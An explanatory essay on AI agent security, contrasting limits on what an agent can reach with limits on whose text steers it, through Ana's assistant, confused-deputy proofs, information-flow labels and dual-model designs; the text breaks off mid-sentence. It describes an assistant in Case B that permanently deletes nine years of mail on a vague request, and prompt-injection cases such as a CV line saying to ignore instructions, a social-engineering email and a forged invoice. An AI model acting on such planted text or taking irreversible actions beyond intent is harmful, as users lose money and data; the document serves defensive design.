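# Why limiting what an agent can reach differs from limiting what it should believe

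## What an agent can reach and whose text it heeds

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a mail client, a bank's payment service or a command line. Because a model only produces text, it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments (a recipient, an amount, a file path). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a cycle in which the model writes a call, the tool's response is added to the conversation, and the model reads the longer conversation and writes again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026,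 with a growing share built to act rather than only to look things up.

Designers can limit what such an agent can do, or they can limit whose text may steer it. These measures are separate, and an agent can pass a test of one while failing a test of the other. They are easy to confuse because either one reduces the harm a stranger can cause by emailing the agent's owner.

### Limits on reach

Capability scoping means limiting which tools, data and effects an agent can reach, whatever anyone has persuaded it of. (Computer security also has a narrower use of the word *capability*: an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits its use. Neither sense has to do with how skilled a model is.)

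Access tokens control much of what an agent can reach. An access token is a string that a service issues and later accepts as permission to act on someone's account. It is unrelated to the "tokens", or word fragments, that language models process. Access tokens usually carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "email.send". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a scope doesn't specify a task, a recipient, or any limit on the content. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice, and the written policy records both limits correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but includes neither limit. Although every component works as designed, the mail service can only check that the credential is genuine and has no way to refuse to send a different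 text to a different person.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which a program can open only certain files and network addresses. An allowlist is a list of approved hosts, tools or payees, and the software blocks everything else. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides, applies both to an agent reviewing a stranger's code, which contains a planted comment telling AI reviewers to upload a private key. A filesystem sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, which lies outside the project folder, and a network sandbox stops it from uploading to an unapproved host. Both work whether or not the agent notices the trick. However, sandboxes restrict access to files and connections without regard to the purpose of an action. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that wipes a disk, but it cannot determine whether a particular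 email is part of the user's task.

### Limits on influence

Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow instructions in text it should treat only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. Databases had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that keep data and commands apart. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because the recruiter's request and the candidate's CV arrive as one run of text and the model predicts what comes next. He therefore treats the model as a confused deputy (a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them) and warns that this weakness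 may never be fully fixed. He advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions.

Hidden lines such as "ignore your instructions" are now among the cruder prompt injections. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Its example is an ordinary-looking office email about a restructuring, which worked in half of the test attempts against ChatGPT. The email stated that the reader's assistant had full authorization to fetch employee records. This is a claim of fact, but an agent that believes it will act as if it had received an order from someone entitled to give one.

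Provenance is the record of where a piece of text or data came from and what influenced it. Provenance trust means deciding, based on origin, how far a piece of text may steer an agent. This involves deciding separately whether a source is entitled to tell the agent what to do, which is authority to instruct, and whether the agent should take the source's statements as true, which is credibility. For example, an agent should generally believe the balance on a bank statement but should not follow instructions that appear there. The account holder has the authority to order any payment, but she may misremember what she owes.

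The large AI companies make this distinction in their published rules, though they don't always draw the line in the same place. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks sources by authority and gives tool outputs and quoted text the lowest rank, "No Authority". The model should ignore instructions found there unless someone with authority has delegated it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers both credibility and authority. On credibility, it says Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of low-quality websites. On authority, it says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and not as commands. Both documents describe what the companies train for, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully match its rules.

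Zhou and Zhang show why designers have to record what an agent can reach separately from whose text it heeds. Suppose an agent may send a report to "the partner's contact". A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, and a retrieved document asks the agent to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory supplies evidence for a choice the user has already permitted, while the document proposes a disclosure the user never allowed. Restricting what a source can express doesn't help much. If a workflow lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft may leave the company, a "yes" from someone with no right to approve releases would still let the draft out.

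The best evidence that controlling whose instructions an agent follows does not control which claims it believes comes from *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026). The researchers asked coding agents to add one of two software packages from a catalogue. The publisher of the weaker package had added a sentence to its own description, falsely stating that development of the other package had stopped. The sentence gave no instruction, and the publisher posted it under its own name through the normal channel. This attack, which the paper calls a premise attack, succeeded in all 72 pairs in the main test. Across thirteen further agents it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from never on some models to almost always on others. The pairs were built so that the choice depended on the lie and no other catalogue field flatly contradicted it. The results therefore show how agents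 handle such a lie when they meet it, but provide little evidence of how often they would meet one.

Louck and colleagues also tried presenting each description to the agents as its publisher's own statement, but the attack still succeeded all 72 times. The agents repeated the attribution and then reasoned from the claim anyway. The most forceful labelling reduced the attack's success rate to 4.2%, but it harmed honest choices more than deleting the offending sentence did. Recording where a claim came from therefore gives no protection unless some part of the system acts on that record.

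### Ana's three cases

Ana has an assistant that reads her mail, tidies her mailbox and pays her bills, up to 500 euros each. Her plumber has just repaired the boiler.

In Case A, a forger emails Ana an invoice for 240 euros in the plumber's name, with the forger's account number. The assistant pays the invoice, which is well within the limit.

Case B involves no hostile text. Ana types "clear out my old mail", thinking of newsletters, and the assistant permanently deletes nine years of correspondence.

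In Case C, a forger writes in the plumber's name that Ana's payment has arrived, though Ana has paid nothing. The assistant crosses the plumber's genuine invoice off its list and does nothing else.

| | Capability scoping | Authority to instruct | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false account number | The 500-euro cap limits the loss; a list of saved payees prevents it | Little help: Ana herself ordered the paying of bills | Prevents it, if the assistant confirms the number elsewhere |
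| B: careless instruction | Prevents it, if the assistant can archive mail but not delete it | No help: Ana is entitled to give the order | No help |
| C: false news of payment | No help: there is no forbidden action to block | No help: the message contains no order | Prevents it, if the assistant looks at the bank's records |

Researchers already test agents on attacks similar to the forged invoice. In a banking task in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and text planted in the bill tries to redirect the money to the attacker's account. The crude version of that text is a block of orders addressed to the AI assistant, which a filter that scores each sentence removes. Case A is harder for such a filter to detect, because every honest invoice also has an account number on it. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a bill-payment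 assistant that retrieves an invoice with an attacker's note attached. In one observed run, the assistant chose the attacker's account holder as payee, which shows that this can happen but not how often. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a variant called parameter manipulation, in which a user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a fake "Correction" entry inflates the bill. The agent picks the right tool, which it has permission to use, and the right colleague, but sends the wrong amount.

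*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, considers an invoice whose hidden text swaps the vendor's account number. Its controls include a read-only agent and human confirmation of sensitive values such as bank accounts. A read-only agent prevents this fraud because it cannot make payments. Ana's bank could use a less restrictive control and let her agent pay only saved payees, which would block the forger's account but also anyone she has not paid before. Louck and colleagues describe the same problem with software packages. Requiring the user to name the package prevents the agent from choosing one, but accepting any name from the catalogue also allows the attacker's package.

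The saved-payee list limits what the agent can reach, but it can also stand in for a judgement about credibility because somebody checked those account numbers earlier, on better evidence than an email. When nobody has checked the number, as with a new payee, the list can only block the payment. It would be less trouble for Ana if the software asked her to confirm an account number only when it is new and comes from her mail, but the software would have to track where the number came from.

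In Case B, distrusting outsiders would not have saved Ana's letters, because the instruction came from Ana, who had every right to give it. The Model Spec puts an assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop" under the same heading, misaligned goals, as one misled by a malicious website, but the two need different remedies. OpenAI's answer is an agreed scope of autonomy, a record of the tools, time and money the assistant may use. The company compares this to least privilege, the security rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. For a request much like Ana's, the Model Spec would have the assistant offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Those steps depend on the model behaving well, whereas a mail permission that covers archiving but not permanent deletion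 would stop the model from permanently deleting mail even if it tried.

The UT Austin slides rightly put scoping and provenance in separate rows of a table, but they describe scoping as a way to keep a successful injection from turning into a harmful action. That description is too narrow, because Ana's lost correspondence involves no injection. A designer who took it literally might decide that an agent reading only trusted text needs no limits.

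Case C is hard to handle with permissions alone. OpenAI compares an agent to a clerk at a refund desk, whom customers will sometimes deceive, perhaps by claiming that a refund never went through. The company advises assuming that some lies will work and using fixed rules to limit how much any customer can get. Ana's 500-euro cap is one such rule. It works because a lie at the refund desk leads to a payment, and the cap limits its size. In Case C, the lie leaves the plumber unpaid, so there is no payment to limit, and the assistant stays within its cap, its payee list and its sandbox.

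OpenAI also warns that recognising a sophisticated injection becomes as hard as recognising a lie. It is easier for Ana's assistant to ignore the message and check her bank's list of transactions. Louck and colleagues propose something similar based on standing, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make claims about a given subject. Software can often determine this without knowing whether the claim is true. Their catalogue ties each entry to a verified publisher, but the name at the top of an email does not verify who sent it. The plumber would have standing to say that his money had arrived, but the forger using his name does not. The assistant can check with the bank only if it has permission to read Ana's transactions, so a designer who removed that permission as a precaution would leave it with only the forger's claim to rely on.

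### Two graphs and one tool call

Surapani and colleagues ask designers to draw two graphs of the same system. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. It runs from the human user through the company that deploys the agent, the main agent and any helper agents to the tool endpoints, which are the services that carry out requests. In a well-built system, the authority narrows at each step. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. It runs from the user's instructions, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool outputs to the points where the system acts.

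A tool endpoint appears in both graphs. Ana's mailbox is at the end of a line of delegation because she has authorised her assistant to read it, and at the start of a line of influence because strangers' words reach the assistant through it. Surapani and colleagues trace how that goes wrong in a similar example. A user asks an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance helper without the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The service can verify who is calling but cannot tell that an email prompted the call.

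They propose checking both graphs when the agent calls a tool. The delegation graph shows what authority is available, and the provenance graph shows whether the content that prompted the call is allowed to use that authority. They argue that "constraining authority without modeling untrusted influence addresses only part of the cause", and that filtering text without constraining authority treats a symptom.

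The forged invoice passes the delegation half of that check, since Ana did authorise payments of this size. The provenance half shows that the account number came from an unverified email, and Surapani and colleagues would have the software apply a stricter rule to any argument from such a source. In the case of Ana's deleted mail, the provenance is sound, but the delegation gave the assistant more power over her mailbox than tidying required. The check misses Case C, the false news of payment. The provenance graph records that the assistant's belief about the bill rests on a stranger's email, but the check runs when an agent calls a tool, and here the assistant makes no payment call. To catch this case, the software would also have to require evidence when the assistant drops a task.

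## Formal proofs: why access tokens stop only some misuse of authority

The idea of checking who influenced an action, as well as who permitted it, predates language-model agents. It comes from research on ordinary programs, where researchers can write down every rule and prove what it prevents. Those programs are far simpler than Ana's assistant, but they share its main weakness. They have their own authority, and some of their input comes from strangers.

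### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could collect statistics in a file there called STAT. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

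Hardy rejects several repairs. The compiler can't block all output to SYSX, because some customers may have a legitimate reason to send output there. Protecting BILL by name isn't enough, since the directory holds other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose.

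Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. A customer who ran the compiler lent it his permissions, and Tymshare had given it others. The compiler needed Tymshare's permission to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files.

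Hardy's remedy is the capability in its narrow sense, which joins the name of a resource to the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each customer would hand over a capability for his own output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over.

Most access tokens do less than capabilities. A mail token doesn't specify a recipient, so the agent chooses one separately, much as the compiler's customer typed a file name. So any attack that works against capabilities will also work against ordinary access tokens.

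Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), turned Hardy's remedy into a general argument. They call authority ambient when a program exercises it without selecting it, and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone with the right to go through. Unix file permissions work this way: a program asks to open a file without presenting a specific credential, and the request succeeds or fails. A program that can't tell its permissions apart can't reserve each one for its proper purpose. Removing ambient authority helps, though Miller and colleagues note that a program can still be fooled if it tries each of its permissions until one works. They prefer a stronger property, "no designation without authority", under which naming a resource always carries the permission to use it. They argue that with this property, the common type of confused deputy, in which a malicious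 party names a resource it isn't allowed to access, "simply cannot occur".

That argument covers attackers who name the resource, but not attackers who influence what a deputy writes to a resource it chose correctly.

### A definition of the attack

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) examined that gap and gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They use a tiny programming language in which a program is a sequence of steps. Each step runs with the authority of a principal, which may be a user, a function or a section of code. Principals are ranked by trust, and ≥ means "at least as trusted as". Every memory cell *r* has an owner, written O(*r*), and a step running with authority ρ may write *r* only if ρ ≥ O(*r*). The attacker can fill one blank step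 with any code, which runs with the attacker's own low authority.

Some cells are protected, meaning that the attacker would like to overwrite them. A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for any attacker code with which it runs to completion, at least one of these conditions holds for each protected cell:

1. The attacker has no control. Whatever other code the attacker had supplied, the cell would have ended with the same value.
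2. The attacker could have written that value directly, by running code alone with the attacker's own authority.

The definition requires that the attacker have some control over the cell, since otherwise there is no attack on it, and that the attacker be unable to write the value directly, since otherwise the attacker wouldn't need a deputy. It doesn't depend on whether the deputy had permission to write the cell, and in every attack that follows, the deputy had that permission.

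Rajani and colleagues then compare ways of running the same program. Plain access control checks ρ ≥ O(*r*) at each write. Their capability version checks earlier, halting the program whenever a step computes a write capability that the step lacks the authority to use. The attacker therefore can't hold a capability for a protected cell or pass one on. They prove that under either method no step can write to a cell beyond its authority.

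### Four programs and a forged invoice

In the programs below, the attacker can write any cell whose name begins with `low` but can't write `high`. The deputy can write them all. An asterisk means "the cell that this one points to".

The simplified compiler is `*low1 := compile(low2)`. The attacker puts source code in `low2` and a pointer to `high` in `low1`, and the deputy overwrites `high` with the compiled program. Plain access control allows this. Capabilities prevent it, because the attacker would first have to produce a write capability for `high`. Rajani and colleagues call this requirement explicit designation.

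The single assignment `high := low` is enough for a value attack. If the attacker writes 42 to `low`, `high` becomes 42, and if the attacker writes 41, `high` becomes 41. The attacker therefore controls the value of `high` but couldn't have written either number there directly, so both conditions fail. Capabilities don't prevent this, because the deputy's code contains the capability for `high` and the attacker never touches it. The researchers compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes a stranger's text to a database that the stranger can't reach.

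An attacker can also choose which branch a deputy takes, as in `if low then high := 41 else high := 42`. The deputy's programmer chose both numbers, and no data from the attacker reaches `high`, but its final value still depends on the attacker's choice of branch.

The remaining program is `*low1 := low2`, where `low1` contained a write capability for `high` before the attacker's code ran. Without supplying or even reading that capability, the attacker writes 42 in `low2`, and the deputy uses the stored capability to copy 42 into `high`.

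Ana's forged invoice is a value attack. Her assistant already has permission to pay, and the forger supplies only an account number, which the assistant copies from the email into the payment order. A different number would have produced a different payment, and the forger couldn't have given Ana's bank the order himself. More finely divided permissions would stop this attack. If the assistant had no general permission to pay, only one capability for each saved payee with the account number fixed inside it, the forger would have to supply a capability for his own account, which he doesn't have. The value attack would become an attempt at explicit designation, which capabilities stop. A saved-payee list can therefore replace a judgement about the account number. It can't replace a judgement about the amount, which the assistant still copies from the email, or about which saved payee is owed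 money, a branch that an email can still influence.

In their Theorem 4, Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack, but only under two assumptions. When the program starts, no memory cell may contain a capability for a protected cell that the attacker can't write directly. The code of a trusted step may not contain such a capability either, unless the programmer has deliberately marked that step as an exception. Under these assumptions, no ordinary step ever writes to such a protected cell, so the attacker trivially has no control over it. The researchers concede that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. With these restrictions, Ana's assistant would not have permission to pay bills.

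### Tracking who influenced a value

The alternative is to keep the access check and add explicit provenance tracking, which labels every value with a trust level no higher than that of the owner of any cell the program read to compute it. The system checks these labels before a trusted step writes a protected cell. This catches the value attack, since the value copied from `low` has a low label, but it misses the branch, where the program writes a constant.

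Theorem 5 gives the conditions under which explicit tracking prevents all confused deputy attacks. Trusted code still must not contain capabilities for protected cells. The condition on memory is weaker than in Theorem 4, because only cells the attacker can't write must be free of such capabilities. A capability in an untrusted cell is harmless, since it gets a low label when the deputy reads it.

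Full provenance tracking also records influence through branches and loops. It allows a step to write a value into cell *r* only if

ρ ≥ O(*r*)  and  ℓᵣ ⊓ ℓᵥ ⊓ pc ≥ O(*r*)

where

- ρ is the authority with which the step runs,
- O(*r*) is the owner of the cell,
- ℓᵣ is the label on the reference, recording who influenced the choice of cell,
- ℓᵥ is the label on the value, recording who influenced what the step writes,
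- pc, short for "program counter", is a label recording who influenced whether the program reached this step at all,
- ⊓ combines labels into the most trusted label that is no more trusted than any of them.

The pc label starts at the highest level of trust. The system combines pc with the label of the condition when the program enters a branch or loop, and restores the earlier label when the program leaves. In the branch attack, `low` lowers pc, so the deputy can't write to `high`. In the value attack, the value carries the low label. When the deputy follows a pointer that the attacker supplied or a capability stored in an untrusted cell, the low label is on the reference.

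The condition on ρ limits reach, and the condition on the labels limits influence. Both are needed, because each rules out programs that the other allows. The deputy in the value attack has enough authority but violates the condition on the labels. An untrusted program that tries to write its own constant into `high` satisfies the condition on the labels and fails because it lacks authority.

Rajani and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that full provenance tracking "unconditionally" prevents every confused deputy attack, with no assumptions about the code or the initial contents of memory. Gallo (2026) points out in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* that "unconditionally" is relative to their small language, and that the theorem drops the restrictions the other methods need but still relies on a system that observes every read, write and branch.

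The researchers ran ten example programs through all four methods. In the table, "no guarantee" means that the program breaks the assumptions of the relevant theorem.

| Program | Attack possible? | Plain access control | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compiler writes to a cell the caller names | Yes | Runs | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| 2. Copies an untrusted value into a protected cell | Yes | Runs | No guarantee | Halts | Halts |
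| 3. Branches on an untrusted value, then writes a protected cell | Yes | Runs | No guarantee | No guarantee | Halts |
| 4. Writes through a capability stored in an untrusted cell | Yes | Runs | No guarantee | Halts | Halts |
| 5. Program 1 with a billing file added | Yes | Runs | Halts | Halts | Halts |
| 6. Writes a constant to a trusted cell | No | Runs | No guarantee | No guarantee | Runs |
| 7. Copies a stored capability between untrusted cells | No | Runs | No guarantee | Runs | Runs |
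| 8. Copies a less trusted value into a more trusted cell, with no attacker present | No | Runs | Runs | Halts | Halts |
| 9. Program 7 with cells the attacker can't write | No | Runs | No guarantee | No guarantee | Runs |
| 10. Branches on a less trusted value, then writes a more trusted cell, with no attacker present | No | Runs | Runs | Runs | Halts |

Plain access control lets all ten programs run, including the five with attacks. Full provenance tracking halts those five, but it also halts programs 8 and 10, which are harmless. Explicit tracking halts program 2, but Theorem 5 doesn't guarantee this because the program's code contains a capability for the protected cell. Strictly, the entry for program 2 should be "no guarantee".

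The two harmless programs halt because the labels record who could have written a cell, not whether anyone hostile did. Anyone can email Ana, so an account number from an email has a low label whether the forger or the plumber sent it. Full provenance tracking would block the forged invoice and every honest one.

In *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), Gallo says that capabilities completely rule out the classical confused deputy within a single step, but that danger remains in chains of steps, where a program may use a permission it holds on behalf of a request that never carried that permission. He proposes a different rule, under which each step's set of permissions can shrink along the chain but can't grow. If Cᵢ is the set at step *i*, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no later step can use a permission that the original request lacked. His later paper extends the rule to steps with several causes, which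 ordinarily keep only the permissions that all the causes share.

Gallo shows that his rule can exclude all four of the attacks above if the system records every cause. He acknowledges that when every cause of a step already carries the necessary permission, his rule lets an untrusted source influence the value, which full provenance tracking may forbid. In the forged invoice example, the rule blocks the payment if the designer models the email as a cause with no permission to pay, but allows it if the designer models the email only as something the assistant read while carrying out Ana's request.

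Full provenance tracking also assumes that everyone's code, including the attacker's, runs on a system that keeps accurate labels. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, drop that assumption and put all the checks in the honest programs. One of their examples is a currency exchange that takes payment by calling a function the customer supplies. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payout function instead, and the exchange pays him when it should be charging him. The attack works like the one on Hardy's compiler, with a function in place of a file name. Ren and colleagues report that similar attacks have cost real services millions of dollars. In their design, the exchange marks any call to a customer's function as coming from an untrusted context, and the payout function refuses such calls.

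A computer-checked proof shows that an attacker who lies about what a function does gains nothing over one who follows the rules. A proof of the converse shows that the checks leave rule-abiding attackers as capable as before. Without the converse, a system that refused every call would satisfy the theorem. Theorem 4 is somewhat trivial in a similar way, because it holds only to the extent that trusted code almost never gets to write anything important.

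### Endorsement and the billing file

Some untrusted influence has to be allowed. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler story, the compiler itself writes the billing file and calculates the charge from the program the customer submits. The customer must be able to affect that file without overwriting it. Program 5 in the table therefore adds the step `bill := billing(source)` to the compiler. Because the customer supplies `source` and may not write `bill` himself, full provenance tracking would normally halt this step too, and the service could never charge anyone.

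The researchers let the programmer mark such a step as endorsed. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. An endorsed step skips the test on labels but still needs enough authority to write the cell. The definition of a confused deputy attack excludes endorsed steps, on the grounds that a deputy that acts on someone else's input on purpose isn't confused. Program 5 still counts as vulnerable because the step that writes the compiled program isn't endorsed.

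The safety of an endorsed step depends entirely on what the step does. Theorem 6 places no condition on the `billing` function. If the function charged whatever price the customer typed in a source code comment, the theorem would still hold and he could compile for free. Endorsement works for this compiler only if the function is narrow enough that the customer can't change the charge without changing the program he wants compiled.

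Ana's assistant needs an endorsed step of the same kind, such as one that accepts an account number after Ana has confirmed it by phone. If a programmer instead endorsed the whole job of reading an invoice and paying it, the assistant would accept the forger's number without any check on where it came from.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow* proposes a limit on endorsement called transparent endorsement, which forbids a program to endorse information that the party supplying it could not have read. In a sealed-bid auction, this would stop a bidder from submitting a rival's encrypted bid as his own. It wouldn't stop Ana's forger, who can read his own account number. Ren and colleagues accept that any endorsement carries some danger, because it lets an untrusted party influence trusted state. But they consider it indispensable, since applications couldn't use an operating system if their requests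 had no effect on it.

### Biba's integrity levels

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba worked out integrity rules for shared military computers. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level. Biba's best-known rule, strict integrity, lets a program read only data at its own level or above, and modify only data at its own level or below. This prevents untrustworthy data from reaching trusted data through any chain of programs. If Ana's assistant had a high enough level to make payments, it couldn't open her email.

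Biba also described a low-water mark rule, under which a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read. Ana's assistant could open her email, but then it couldn't pay anyone until someone restarted it. Biba considered this awkward because a program can lose the access it needs to finish its work. Full provenance tracking lowers the label of each value separately instead of demoting the whole program, so an assistant that had read the forged invoice could still pay the rent to an account that Ana typed in. That depends on keeping the account number Ana typed separate from the one in the invoice, which is easy in a small programming language and much harder when a language model reads everything as one text.

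Biba's ring rule keeps levels fixed and restricts only writing. A program may read anything, and its programmer is responsible for checking what it reads. This is close to plain access control, and the assistant would pay the forger under this rule. Another variant records how far untrusted data has spread but blocks nothing, so an administrator could only discover the fraud afterwards.

### Harms outside the definition

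These rules all protect data from improper changes but don't keep it secret. Rajani and colleagues let a step read any cell for which it holds a read capability, and their definition compares only the final contents of protected cells. A program that copied Ana's letters to a place where the forger could read them would satisfy their definition. Ren and colleagues also set confidentiality aside.

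Permission checks can't fully close this gap. *DelegateGuard* (2026) presents a permission system for agents that hand work to one another. It proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and that outsiders can observe. In work on confidentiality, the counterpart to the limits on endorsement is robust declassification. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) describes it as the requirement that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches.

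The definition also covers only runs that finish, so a program stopped partway counts as safe. Suppose Ana's assistant pays the plumber unless an email reports that he already has his money, and the forger sends the false news that her payment has arrived. The assistant's decision branches on untrusted text, so full provenance tracking stops it before it can pay. The plumber goes unpaid, even though the forger has changed no protected cell.

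The definition also excludes harm done by a trusted party. When Ana's careless instruction led her assistant to delete nine years of mail, no attacker had any control over the result, so the assistant was not a confused deputy by that definition. Full provenance tracking would also have allowed the deletion, because the assistant had permission to delete mail and the instruction came from Ana.

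## Formal models of agents built on language models

In the small language that Rajani, Garg and Rezk studied, each step reads only the memory cells it names, so the software can keep the account number Ana typed apart from the one in the forged invoice. A language model reads its whole context (all the text in front of it) each time it writes a word, so any part of the invoice may have influenced any part of the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. For now, a cautious system has to assume that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote, and treat the whole reply as untrusted if even one email in the context is untrusted.

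### How one email taints a conversation

Suppose Ana tells her assistant to pay her bills and types in the account number for her rent. The table shows Case A under the cautious rule. The payment tool accepts a request only if it and all its details are labeled "trusted".

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions and the tool descriptions | Trusted | Trusted |
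| Ana's request, with the rent account number | Trusted | Trusted |
| The model asks to read new mail | Trusted | Trusted |
| The mail tool returns the forged invoice | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The model asks to pay 240 euros to the forger's account | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The model asks to pay the rent to the account Ana typed | Untrusted | Untrusted |

The tool correctly rejects the forger's payment, but it also rejects the rent payment. Although the rent account number is correct, the model wrote it after reading the invoice, so the software can't rule out that the invoice changed it. Biba's low-water mark rule had the same drawback.

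In an ordinary program, a branch that depends on untrusted data eventually ends, and the pc label returns to its earlier level. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents, points out that an agent that chooses its next step after every observation never leaves the branch. Each later action inherits every label so far, which researchers call label creep, and the task stalls within a few steps.

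A new conversation starts with a clean label, but an agent's saved notes can carry over from earlier ones. Ana's assistant might save the forger's account number to its memory and read it back the next day. *MemLineage* (2026) observes that FIDES, a labelling system from Microsoft researchers, erases its labels at the end of each run, so the note could come back without one. *Kairos* (2026) prevents this by giving anything the agent writes the combined labels of everything it read beforehand, but this spreads the labels further. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each saved item according to its own sources. This keeps the agent usable, but an attacker who obscures the boundary between sources could get an item a better label than it should have.

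### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If Ana asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works as follows:

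1. The controller gives Ana's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller does so without showing the privileged model the text.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show Ana `$VAR2`, which it has never read.

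Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its reply is one of them and pass it on.

This protects the plan. If the invoice contained a hidden order to delete Ana's mail, the quarantined model might attempt to follow it but would have no tool to do so, and the privileged model would never receive the order.

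An attacker can still change the values the plan uses. To pay the plumber, the privileged model plans to fetch the invoice, have the quarantined model extract the account number and the amount, and send the money. The forged invoice doesn't change that plan. The quarantined model correctly copies the forger's account number from the invoice, and the controller sends the money to that account.

An attacker can also corrupt the extraction itself. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts a Google DeepMind example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Instructions planted in the notes get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. DeepMind's system, CaMeL, records where each value came from and, according to Willison, asks the user before sending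 mail to an unknown address taken from an email.

Once the system labels each value separately, it can allow Ana's rent payment and block the forged one. The decision to pay and the rent account number are trusted, while the account number and amount from the invoice are untrusted. In *SPA* (2026), the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs, so passing text through that model can't make it look more trustworthy.

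This works only if the rule covers the account number. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) discusses a policy that accepts any tool call the model generated from trusted inputs. A payment planned before anyone opened the invoice satisfies that policy, whatever account number is later filled in.

Like full provenance tracking, the stricter rule blocks the plumber's real invoice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, and note that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. Labels track influence, but to pay the plumber, the assistant needs support for his account number, such as the bank's list of saved payees.

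### The LLMbda calculus

Willison called his own design "pretty bad", partly because a single programming mistake could leak untrusted text to the privileged model. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) address this risk with a small programming language called LLMbda. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions that theorists use to model larger ones. They prove that labels in LLMbda always follow the data.

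An LLMbda program can send text to a language model, receive a reply, copy the conversation for temporary use, and clear it. The reply may be code, which the program then runs. A value's label can include two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret, and a value with neither is trusted and public. A conversation takes the marks of every message the program sends to it. The model's code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so everything it computes has at least those marks. A program can implement a quarantined model in a few lines that copy the conversation, clear the copy, send a question there, and keep only the labelled answer.

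The main theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs can't change any result that the program labels trusted. The exact statement has to allow for models that answer at random and for programs that never finish. For every observer level *m*,

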